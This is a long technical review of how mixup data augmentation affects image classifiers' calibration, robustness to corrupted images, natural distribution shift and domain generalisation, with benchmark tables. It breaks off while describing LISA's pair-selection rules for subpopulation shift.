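Calibration error is the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. If a network is 80% confident in a group of predictions but only 60% of them are right, the gap is 20 points. On CIFAR-10, mixup cuts calibration error on corrupted images from 22.7% to 12.1% but raises it on clean images from 6.4% to 12.5%. Mixup makes the network less confident on all images, which brings its confidence closer to its accuracy on corrupted images but leaves it too low on clean images, since the network nearly always gets those right.

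In anomaly detection, the network has to recognise images unlike any of its training classes. The score is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation of familiar and unfamiliar images. Mixup lowers the score by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.0 points on CIFAR-100.

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues also varied the pictures that PixMix blends into CIFAR-100 images. With only altered copies of the training image, the error on corrupted images was 34.1%. Adding 300,000 ordinary photographs gave 34.5%, fractals alone 32.3%, and feature visualisations alone 30.3%. Blending in other photographs therefore had no visible benefit over using altered copies alone. PixMix keeps the original label, so this is not a direct test of mixup, but it suggests that blending in a second photograph is not particularly useful for handling corruption.

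### Corrupted ImageNet images

On ImageNet, mixup comes closer to the specialised methods. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues started from a pre-trained ResNet-50 and trained it for another 90 epochs with each method. They tested on ImageNet-C and on a second benchmark of ten corruptions from *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021). These include checkerboards, sparkles and wave patterns, and are about as hard for a standard network as the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Testing on both shows whether a method helps with corruption in general or only with the types in ImageNet-C.

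| Training | Clean error | ImageNet-C, mCE | Second benchmark, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 78.2 | 61.0 |
| Mixup | 22.7 | 72.7 | 55.0 |
| CutMix | 22.9 | 77.8 | 59.8 |
| AugMix, no consistency loss | 22.8 | 71.0 | 56.5 |
| PixMix | 22.6 | 65.8 | 44.3 |

On ImageNet-C, mixup lowers the mCE by 5.5 points, slightly less than this version of AugMix does. On the second benchmark, mixup beats AugMix by 1.5 points and does better on eight of the ten corruptions. Some of AugMix's lead on ImageNet-C may therefore depend on operations that happen to resemble that benchmark's corruptions. On the smaller datasets, however, AugMix remains well ahead of mixup even on new corruptions.

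The consistency loss would probably widen AugMix's lead on ImageNet-C. In their own experiments, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues lowered the mCE by 12.2 points with the full method, from 80.6% to 68.4%. The version without the consistency loss lowered it by 7.2 points.

*NoisyMix* reports accuracy instead of mCE. Averaged over all ImageNet-C corruptions, accuracy was 39.2% for a standard ResNet-50, 46.2% with mixup, 48.3% with AugMix and 32.1% with adversarial training. These networks came from different research groups, so some of the differences may reflect other training details.

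### Gains beyond clean accuracy

A network that is more accurate on clean images should also be somewhat more accurate on corrupted ones. We can see how much of mixup's gain on corrupted images this explains by comparing the share of errors mixup removes on clean and corrupted images.

| Dataset and experiment | Clean error, standard → mixup | Share removed | Corrupted error, standard → mixup | Share removed |
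|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, *AugMix* | 5.4 → 5.2 | 4% | 29.0 → 23.5 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, *PixMix* | 4.4 → 4.2 | 5% | 26.4 → 21.0 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, *NoisyMix* | 4.7 → 4.2 | 11% | 26.2 → 19.6 | 25% |
| CIFAR-100, *PixMix* | 21.3 → 21.1 | 1% | 50.0 → 48.0 | 4% |
| CIFAR-100, *NoisyMix* | 22.3 → 20.3 | 9% | 51.6 → 45.8 | 11% |
| ImageNet, *NoisyMix* | 23.9 → 22.5 | 6% | 60.8 → 53.8 | 12% |

On CIFAR-10, mixup improves accuracy on corrupted images by clearly more than better clean accuracy would explain. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues tested four architectures, and one of them became slightly worse on clean images with mixup while its error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 30.8% to 24.6%.

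The evidence is weaker on CIFAR-100. If the *NoisyMix* network's error had fallen by the same proportion on corrupted images as on clean ones, its error on corrupted images would have dropped by 4.6 points, compared with the actual drop of 5.8. On ImageNet, the same calculation accounts for about half of the seven-point drop.

Equal shares are only a rough benchmark. A better test would plot clean accuracy against corrupted accuracy for many standard networks, as Taori and colleagues did for natural shifts, and check whether mixup networks lie above the trend.

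Gains in clean accuracy do not always carry over to corrupted images. In *NoisyMix*, CutMix lowered the clean error on ImageNet by 2.5 points, more than mixup did, but lowered the error on ImageNet-C by only 1.8 points. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the clean error by 1.2 points but raised the error on corrupted images by 0.8 points.

The measured benefit of mixup on CIFAR-100-C varies between experiments. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) concluded that mixup offers no substantial improvement there, based partly on the AugMix experiments, which showed a gain of three points. *NoisyMix* later found gains of 5.8 and 6.5 points for two architectures, each averaged over five training runs.

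### Which corruptions mixup helps with

The next table shows mixup's gains for each corruption, averaged over the five severities. The CIFAR columns give the percentage-point increase in accuracy for the ResNet-18 networks in *NoisyMix*. The ImageNet column gives the reduction in error relative to AlexNet, from experiments by Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
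|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 12.2 | 5.1 | 9 |
| Shot noise | 9.1 | 5.7 | 8 |
| Impulse noise | 1.3 | −2.9 | 7 |
| Defocus blur | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3 |
| Glass blur | 16.1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Motion blur | 6.0 | 7.8 | 4 |
| Zoom blur | 6.5 | 6.9 | 2 |
| Snow | 5.9 | 8.9 | 7 |
| Frost | 9.6 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Fog | 2.8 | 5.7 | 7 |
| Brightness | 0.6 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Contrast | 11.8 | 12.8 | 11 |
| Elastic distortion | 3.2 | 4.2 | 2 |
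| Pixelation | 5.3 | 6.9 | 5 |
| JPEG compression | 2.8 | 4.9 | 5 |

Mixup improves accuracy on almost every type of corruption. The gain on reduced contrast is among the three largest on all three datasets, and the gain on frost is always among the four largest. Gains on other types are less consistent. For example, glass blur has the largest gain on CIFAR-10-C and none on ImageNet-C.

The small gain for fog on CIFAR-10-C is partly a ceiling effect. The standard network already classifies 88.4% of those images correctly, so mixup's 2.8-point gain removes 24% of the errors, similar to the 23% removed by its 12.2-point gain for Gaussian noise.

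Mixup plausibly helps with the contrast corruption because it trains the network on main images with reduced contrast. With λ = 0.7, two pixels with brightness 200 and 100 contribute 140 and 70 to the blend, so the difference between them shrinks from 100 to 70. Mixup also lays a second photograph over the main image, much as the frost corruption lays a picture over the original. No experiment has isolated either effect.

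### Testing the frequency account

Yin and colleagues argued that networks that ignore fine detail do better in noise but worse in fog and at low contrast. They did not test mixup, but their CIFAR-10-C results make a useful comparison. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to standard training, in percentage points. The first three columns of results are from their wide residual network, and the last is from the ResNet-18 in *NoisyMix*.

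| Corruption | Training on noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | +24.6 | +15.0 | +10.6 | +9.1 |
| Glass blur | +23.7 | +23.4 | +19.4 | +16.1 |
| Fog | −18.0 | −17.3 | +4.7 | +2.8 |
| Contrast | −25.2 | −5.3 | +13.0 | +11.8 |

Mixup's pattern of accuracy across types of corruption closely resembles AutoAugment's. Neither method matches training on noise when the test images are noisy, but neither loses accuracy on images with fog or low contrast. If mixup worked mainly by making the network ignore fine detail, it should have lost accuracy on fog and low contrast.

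The same trade-off is more extreme for adversarial training on ImageNet. *NoisyMix* reports that an adversarially trained network had 6.2% accuracy in fog, compared with 45.8% for a standard network. Mixup raised accuracy by 11.7 points in fog, to 57.5%, and by almost as much, 11.2 points, for Gaussian noise.

Yin and colleagues suggest that varied augmentation avoids the trade-off because it does not push the network towards one range of frequencies. Mixup uses only one operation, but each blend adds a different photograph, whose broad areas of light and dark, edges and textures disturb the image across many frequencies. The disturbance is strongest at low frequencies, as is typical of photographs, and fog and contrast changes are concentrated there too.

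Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, since training a network on noise with the frequency profile of fog made it worse on foggy images. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad patterns, because broad patterns contain most of the information in natural images.

### Smooth corruptions and severity

Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, argue that mixup mainly helps with smooth corruptions, such as fog and reduced contrast, because these resemble blends of images. They combined mixup with knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the predictions of a larger "teacher". They trained the teacher on ordinary images, then trained the student on the teacher's predictions for blended images.

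The students were tested on six CIFAR-100-C corruptions. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the strongest teacher's student was than a baseline student without a teacher.

| Corruption | Lowest severity | Highest severity | Average over five severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 6.3 | 39.0 | 19.1 |
| Motion blur | 7.8 | 13.3 | 11.0 |
| Fog | 5.9 | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 13.9 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
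| JPEG compression | 6.0 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Pixelation | 5.4 | −1.4 | 1.5 |

Contrast shows by far the largest average gain, but fog does no better than motion blur, which removes fine detail. The gains for contrast, fog and motion blur grow with severity, while the gain for noise fades. This partly reflects how hard each test is. At the lowest severity, the baseline student is already nearly as accurate in fog as on clean images, so there is little room for improvement. In the heaviest noise, both students misclassify more than 90% of images.

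These results provide little evidence about mixup itself, because the baseline student had probably trained with mixup too. Medina and colleagues describe it that way in most places, and its clean accuracy matches that of their mixup-only student. If so, the table measures the benefit of the teacher. The strongest teacher had also pre-trained on ImageNet, and its student was 5.2 points more accurate than the baseline on clean images.

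The comparisons between mixup and standard training do not show that mixup generally helps more with smooth corruptions. Their results for contrast are consistent, but on ImageNet-C mixup helps as much with noise as with fog. The comparisons also count against the claim that mixup itself makes networks more vulnerable to pixelation, since accuracy on pixelated images rises by five to seven points in both CIFAR experiments. Those figures are averages over severities, however, so they could hide a loss at the highest ones.

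### Occlusion

Occlusion hides part of the object in an image. In 2025 tests of DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, accuracy with half of the image hidden was 67.9% without mixing and 71.9% with mixup. With 90% hidden, it was 34.1% without mixing and 33.1% with mixup. The four-point gain with half of the image hidden disappeared at 90%, and some of that gain may reflect better accuracy on complete images.

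*An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* points out that a network has to use many features of a class, not only the most distinctive one, to classify a partly hidden object. Mixup may encourage this a little, because the second photograph can obscure details of the first. But both photographs remain faintly visible everywhere, so the network never has to classify an image with a whole region missing. Cutout and CutMix require this because they remove part of each image.

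### Combined methods and the best scores

Although plain mixup made AugMix worse, other ways of mixing images can improve it. Kim and colleagues combined pairs of AugMix images using Puzzle Mix, which keeps the important parts of both images visible. Compared with AugMix alone, this lowered error by 2.3 points on CIFAR-100-C and by 4.0 points on clean images. It also needed less computation than AugMix's consistency loss. Puzzle Mix's careful placement of image parts may avoid some of the misleading blends that plain mixup creates.

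NoisyMix combines AugMix's image alterations and consistency loss with noise and with blending of both the pixels and the network's internal representations. In experments with a wide residual network, noise alone raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-C by 2.1 points and blending alone by 5.8. Together they raised it by 11.3 points, more than the sum of their separate gains. AugMix's image alterations alone added 16.6 points, and the complete method added 24.5, bringing accuracy to 71.9%.

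NoisyMix has an advantage on benchmarks that contain noise, because it trains on noise. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C is 4.0 points higher than AugMix's, but the lead falls to 1.9 points when the three noise corruptions are excluded. The same problem applies to noisy mixup, the method designed to thicken decision boundaries.

Adding CutMix to PixMix raised the error on the corrupted images of CIFAR-100-C from 30.5% to 30.9%, but lowered the error on clean images by 0.4 points.

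More recent work adds variety from outside the training set. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, use a million synthetic images generated by a diffusion model. They repaint some of these images, each in the style of one of 1,000 pictures, mostly paintings. Synthetic images often have unrealistic textures. Repainting replaces these with arbitrary textures but keeps the shapes of the objects, so the network has to rely more on shape, which corruption damages less than texture.

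The repainted images look much less like real photographs by a standard measure of image quality, but they are more useful for training. On CIFAR-100, when 70% of the training images were synthetic, repainting 40% to 50% of the synthetic ones gave the best results.

The approach combines well with TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation to each image, but not with all augmentations. Siedel and colleagues reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C, which they describe as the best results at the end of 2025. On TinyImageNet-C, the corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, the best result was 50.86%. NoisyMix had previously led the RobustBench rankings for the two CIFAR benchmarks. In the NoisyMix experiments, networks trained with mixup alone reached about 81% on CIFAR-10-C and 54% on CIFAR-100-C.

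## Mixup under natural distribution shift

Mixup helps much less with unedited images from a new source than with artificially corrupted ones. For networks trained on ImageNet, it adds one to three percentage points of accuracy on drawings and other artistic depictions of familiar objects, but almost nothing on newly collected photographs. When the test images come from a different hospital, camera or visual style, its gains and losses roughly cancel out.

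### Four more test sets for ImageNet models

Besides ImageNetV2, the newly collected counterpart of ImageNet's test set, researchers use four others that share all or some of ImageNet's classes. An ImageNet network needs no retraining for any of them:

- **ObjectNet** shows objects in many different scenes. It has 113 classes in common with ImageNet.
- **ImageNet-R** has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys and tattoos. ImageNet's own annotators were told to accept only photographs.
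- **ImageNet-Sketch** consists of sketches.
- **ImageNet-A** contains photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The researchers discarded the ones it got right.

*RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested mixup on ImageNetV2 and on all of these except ObjectNet. The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50, averaged over five training runs.

| Test set | Standard | Mixup | Gain |
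|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.60 | 77.15 | 0.55 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.53 | 64.58 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.41 | 39.05 | 2.64 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.72 | 26.34 | 1.62 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.76 | 3.29 | 0.53 |

Both networks do badly on all the shifted sets except ImageNetV2, and mixup closes little of the gap. With mixup, accuracy on ImageNet-R is still 38 points lower than on ImageNet, although the two figures cover different numbers of classes.

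Pinto and colleagues also tested mixup on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newly collected test sets for CIFAR-10. Mixup raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 points, depending on the network and test set. It removed 18% to 23% of the errors on the original test images but only 6% to 13% of those on the new ones.

### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is the part of a model's accuracy under shift that its ordinary accuracy does not predict. Taori and colleagues calculate it from a trend line fitted to 78 standard ImageNet models. For a model f with accuracy acc₁ on the original test set and acc₂ on the shifted one, it is

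$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where β gives the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts. The fit uses a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

For example, EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained partly on 300 million extra images, has 88.3% accuracy on ImageNet. The trend predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, to 79.7%. The actual drop is 7.5 points, to 80.8%, so the network's effective robustness is 1.1 points.

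A model can have positive effective robustness and still be a poor choice, because a method can lower accuracy on both test sets while making the drop between them smaller. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test set compared with the same model without the method. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

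The same calculation makes mixup's result on ImageNetV2 look slightly worse. At this level of accuracy, the trend rises by a little more than one point on ImageNetV2 for each point on ImageNet. Mixup's gain of 0.55 points on ImageNet should therefore bring at least as large a gain on ImageNetV2, but the gain in the experiments by Pinto's group was only 0.05. The effective robustness of their mixup network is about half a point lower than that of their standard one.

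Among the models that Taori and colleagues tested, the difference is reversed. The table shows several versions of ResNet-50. DeepAugment passes training images through an image-processing network with randomly distorted weights and internal signals. The third column of figures is in percentage points.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 |
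|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.77 |
| Mixup | 77.5 | 48.2 | −0.54 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 44.7 | −1.10 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.53 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.08 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 62.4 | 32.4 | +0.53 |
| Extra Instagram images | 81.2 | 54.0 | +1.35 |

Mixup's effective robustness is 0.23 points higher than standard training's, but this is well within the normal variation between networks. Four ordinary ResNet-50s with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy have effective robustness between −0.77 and +0.31. Together, the two experiments give no good reason to think that mixup changes effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

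The same mixup network is 6.6 points more accurate than the standard one on corrupted images. Its robustness to synthetic corruption therefore does not carry over to newly collected photographs.

The adversarially trained network's positive effective robustness is of little practical use. The network is slightly more accurate on ImageNetV2 than the trend predicts for a network with 62.4% accuracy, but a standard ResNet-50 is more accurate on both test sets.

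### What augmentation can and cannot do

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models and found that most methods intended to make networks robust, including data augmentation and adversarial training, gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on ObjectNet almost as well as it did on ImageNetV2. Among the ResNet-50 variants, only training on more data gave consistently positive effective and relative robustness across four dataset shifts, though not for every model.

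Some datasets were exceptions. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, where a model has to classify the worst of several nearly identical frames from a short video, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But they were 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the same architecture without adversarial training.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the broader conclusion that augmentation does not help with natural shifts. They introduced ImageNet-R and found that several kinds of augmentation clearly lowered a ResNet-50's error on it:

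| Training | Error on the same 200 ImageNet classes | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| Pre-training on ten times as many labelled images | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| Standard, larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8 | 58.7 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points without lowering it on ordinary photographs, so better accuracy there cannot explain the gain. The methods that helped with synthetic blur also helped with 1,000 naturally blurry photographs.

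But Hendrycks and colleagues also found shifts for which augmentation barely helped or did harm. They trained networks to recognise types of business from Google Street View pictures of storefronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. A standard network's error was 27.2% on new pictures from those countries and 56.7% on pictures from France. AugMix lowered the French error only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. Results were similar in a test with clothing photographs that varied viewpoint, zoom and occlusion, where the methods that did better under shift mostly did better without it too.

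They attribute this to convolutional networks' heavy reliance on surface texture, which is missing or different in a cartoon or a piece of embroidery. Augmentation that distorts texture forces a network to use other features, such as shape, but gives it no information about what French shops look like.

Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and DeepAugment to their study and largely confirmed the result. A ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, but DeepAugment provided no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The two groups therefore agree on most of the measurements and disagree mainly about how much one can conclude from any single kind of shift.

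The results from Pinto's group fit the account given by Hendrycks and colleagues, who did not test mixup themselves. Mixup helps most on renditions and sketches, where textures differ most from those in photographs, and least on ImageNetV2, where textures hardly differ.

Part of mixup's gain on ImageNet-R probably comes from its higher accuracy on ImageNet. Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 raises accuracy by about 2.2 points on ImageNet and 5.2 on ImageNet-R, or roughly 2.4 points on ImageNet-R for each point on ImageNet. At that rate, mixup's 0.55-point gain on ImageNet would add about 1.3 points on ImageNet-R, half of the observed 2.64. This estimate is rough because it relies on only two networks, but it suggests that mixup has a small effect on renditions beyond what its ImageNet gain explains.

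### Training on several domains

Mixup might do better if the training data came from several sources, known as domains, because it could then blend images across them. Blending a photograph with a cartoon, for example, might teach a network to handle styles between the two. Inter-domain mixup blends images from random pairs of training domains.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared mixup with standard training in DomainBed, a set of experiments on seven datasets. They held out one domain at a time for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Except on the two datasets of handwritten digits, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and used ordinary augmentation, such as random cropping and colour changes, with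 every method.

Choosing among the 20 settings is difficult because the test domain is supposed to be unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used three rules:

- Choose the settings with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.
- Leave out each training domain in turn, choose the settings that do best on the omitted domains, and retrain on all of them.
- Choose the settings with the best accuracy on held-out images from the test domain. They call this the oracle rule and do not consider it a valid benchmark, because it uses information that would not be available in practice.

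The next table shows how many percentage points inter-domain mixup gained or lost relative to standard training.

| Dataset | Training domains | Leave one out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | −0.1 | −3.0 | −0.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| VLCS | +0.3 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| PACS | −1.4 | +0.4 | −0.7 |
| Office-Home | +1.5 | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| Terra Incognita | +1.7 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
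| DomainNet | −1.6 | −1.4 | −1.3 |
| Average | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Average accuracy was 67.1% with mixup and 67.0% without it under the training-domain rule, 63.6% and 63.8% when leaving one domain out, and 69.0% and 68.9% under the oracle rule. Without the two digit datasets, which are synthetic, mixup's average lead is still only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

The differences are larger on individual datasets. Mixup always helps on Office-Home, which has pictures of everyday objects in several styles, and always hurts on DomainNet, a larger dataset that also mixes photographs with drawings and paintings, so blending across visual styles does not reliably help or hurt. The gain on Terra Incognita, which has wildlife pictures from cameras in different places, almost disappears under the other two selection rules.

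The selection rule often matters more than the training method. On Terra Incognita, standard training has 46.2% accuracy under the leave-one-domain-out rule and 52.7% under the oracle rule. Tuning a new method more carefully than standard training could easily produce a gain of several points that has nothing to do with the method. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned standard training properly, it beat the best previously published results on the four datasets they compared. None of the eight other methods improved on its average accuracy by more than one point.

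In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained over 85,000 networks with 19 methods, including a version of mixup that blends domains. Their conclusions were somewhat more optimistic. Pre-training and augmentation often brought large gains. Most methods designed for new domains, the category that includes mixup, also helped a little when some groups had few training examples. But the best method varied between datasets and types of shift, and they found no easy way to pick it in advance.

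### Hospitals, cameras and microphones

*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practical uses of machine learning. In one of them, Camelyon17, the task is to predict whether a small image of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and staining is the main source of variation between them. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022), a paper on choosing mixup pairs by label or domain, describes the dataset as 450,000 images from five hospitals. Three hospitals are used for training, the fourth for tuning and the fifth for testing.

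In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) tested plain mixup on this dataset and two others. In iWildCam, also from WILDS, a network identifies animals in photos from cameras that were not used for the training data. In BirdCalls, which they assembled, it identifies birds in recordings from new microphones. Results on these two are F1 scores, which combine the share of a species' examples that the network finds with the share of its identifications of that species that are correct.

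| Dataset | No augmentation | Mixup | Best previous method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 65.2 | 69.4 | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| iWildCam, F1 | 30.2 | 28.9 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| BirdCalls, F1 | 27.8 | 26.3 | 31.8 | 37.8 |

Mixup raises performance by 4.2 points on data from a new hospital but lowers it by 1.3 points for new cameras and 1.5 points for new microphones. Targeted augmentation does much better on all three.

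Gao and colleagues explain the difference by dividing the features that vary between domains into two kinds. Some are useful in every domain, such as a savanna background, which makes an elephant more likely whichever camera took the picture. Others are accidental, such as the exact position of two trees in front of one camera. With only a few training domains, a network can easily mistake accidental features for useful ones, and collecting more images from the same domains does not solve the problem.

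Targeted augmentation changes only the accidental features. For iWildCam, it cuts out the animal and pastes it onto a background from another camera that has photographed the same species. This changes the trees but usually keeps a suitable habitat. For Camelyon17, it randomly varies the stain colours without changing the shapes of the cells.

Plain mixup does not make this distinction. A blend of two wildlife pictures contains both animals and both backgrounds, so it alters the habitat along with the accidental details and can make a small or blurry animal even harder to see. Blending slides from two hospitals, however, produces stain colours between theirs, which may be why the hospital test is the only one of the three where mixup helps. The experiments do not isolate this effect.

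### RegMixup

RegMixup keeps the ordinary loss and adds the mixup loss to it. For each training image it minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\eta\,\ell\big(f(\tilde{x}_i),\tilde{y}_i\big).$$

Pinto and colleagues set η = 1, which gives the original and blended images equal weight, and found that the exact value made little difference.

The extra term allows stronger mixing. In plain mixup, strong mixing makes the training images too unlike the unblended test images, so the best α is usually small, around 0.2. RegMixup always includes the original images in training, and its best α was 10 or 20. At α = 20, about 95% of mixing weights lie between 0.35 and 0.65, so both images are clearly visible in nearly every blend.

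Its gains over standard training on ImageNet are larger than mixup's on every test set. The comparison also includes an ensemble, which averages the predictions of five separately trained networks and takes five times as much computation. All figures are in percentage points.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | +0.55 | +0.05 | +2.64 | +1.62 | +0.53 |
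| RegMixup | +1.08 | +1.13 | +3.35 | +2.26 | +3.20 |
| AugMix | +0.28 | +0.41 | +1.88 | +0.89 | −0.13 |
| Ensemble of five | +1.62 | +2.15 | +2.53 | +2.31 | −0.65 |

On ImageNetV2, RegMixup's gain is about what its higher ImageNet accuracy predicts, so there is again no sign of effective robustness. On ImageNet-R, RegMixup gains 3.35 points. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rises by roughly 2.4 points for each point of ImageNet accuracy, which accounts for 2.6 points of that gain.

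The jump on ImageNet-A is harder to interpret. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 do barely better than guessing on it, but above that level, each extra point on the matching ImageNet classes comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. This happens because the test set was built from images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and it means that a small improvement in accuracy can look like a large improvement in robustness. It does not fully explain RegMixup's gain, since the ensemble is more accurate than RegMixup on ImageNet but less accurate on ImageNet-A. However, the ensemble consists of ResNet-50s, which may share the mistakes used to select the images.

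On CIFAR-10.2, RegMixup raised the accuracy of a wide residual network from 84.8% to 88.1%, compared with 86.6% for mixup and 85.6% for the ensemble. AugMix, which did far better than RegMixup on the synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, reached only 85.9%.

RegMixup also avoids mixup's weakness at anomaly detection, which Pinto and colleagues attribute to mixup networks' low confidence on all images. A network trained with RegMixup stays confident on ordinary images and becomes uncertain only on heavily blended ones. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, standard training scored 96.0%, mixup 87.5% and RegMixup 96.7%.

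RegMixup takes about 1.5 times as long to train as a standard network, while mixup takes about 1.2 times as long. Some of RegMixup's advantage could come from the additional computation.

### More varied training data

Additional data can have a much larger effect than mixup, but a larger dataset does not guarantee one. The ResNet-50 trained with extra Instagram images has an effective robustness of 1.35 points on ImageNetV2, and a ResNet-152 trained on about 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 has 2.1. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images has −0.23. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, as small as 1/32, and found that this changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

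The largest gains are on ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues report that pre-training a large network on a billion Instagram images lowered its error there from 57.5% to 24.2%, a gain more than ten times as large as mixup's 2.6 points. But Instagram contains many drawings and other renditions, so ImageNet-R may hardly be a shift for that network. Pre-training on about 14 million labelled images from the full ImageNet collection, which was meant to exclude renditions, lowered a ResNet-50's error by only 1.1 points. Mixup's gain is larger than that, though it comes from a different experiment, and mixup needs no new images.

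Many networks now start from a large pre-trained model, but DomainBed only partly shows whether mixup helps during fine-tuning. It fine-tuned pre-trained ResNet-50s, which are much smaller than current vision models, on its five non-digit datasets and found almost no average benefit from mixup. More recent research on fine-tuning has tried other approaches, such as *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025), which aims to get some of the benefit of an ensemble from a single network. Its tests include fine-tuning on one visual style from DomainNet and measuring accuracy on the others, which would also suit mixup and RegMixup.

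## Choosing which examples to mix under subpopulation shift

Plain mixup pairs examples at random, so it keeps the imbalances in the training data that hurt accuracy under subpopulation shift. Some methods choose the pairs deliberately. The best known, LISA, had a worst-group accuracy 33 percentage points higher than plain mixup's on Waterbirds. But most of that gain seems to come from showing the network rare groups more often, not from blending images.

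### Why random pairs keep a misleading correlation

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by combining bird photographs with separate pictures of land and water (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), the training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background to tell landbirds from waterbirds would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on every image in the two smallest groups.

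Real networks rely partly on the background. A standard ResNet-50 trained by Sagawa and colleagues had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on its worst group.

Random mixing does not remove this shortcut. A blend of 70% landbird on land and 30% waterbird on water has a background that is 30% water and a label that is 30% waterbird. In 90% of random pairs, both images fit the usual pattern, so the background predicts the mixed label exactly.

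The correlation between label and background doesn't change at all. Let y be 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and let b be 1 for water and 0 for land. For random pairs,

$$\text{Cov}(\tilde y,\tilde b)=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\big]\,\text{Cov}(y,b).$$

Mixing shrinks the variances of the label and the background by the same factor, which cancels out of the correlation between them. In Waterbirds, this correlation stays at 0.87 for any mixing strength α.

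### How LISA chooses pairs

LISA stands for "Learning Invariant Predictors with Selective Augmentation". Yao, Wang and colleagues proposed it in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*. It needs to know the domain of each training example, which in Waterbirds is the background. For each batch, it picks one of two rules at random:

- Intra-label mixing pairs examples with the same label from different domains, such as a landbird on land and a landbird on water. The background varies while the label stays "landbird".
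- Intra-domain mixing pairs examples with different labels from the same domain, such as a landbird and a waterbird that are both on land. The label varies while the background stays land.

For each example in the batch, LISA draws a partner at random from the examples that satisfy the rule, then trains on the mixture of the two. Yao and colleagues used the two rules equally often on datasets with two domains. On CivilComments, which has eight domains, they used only intra-label mixing.

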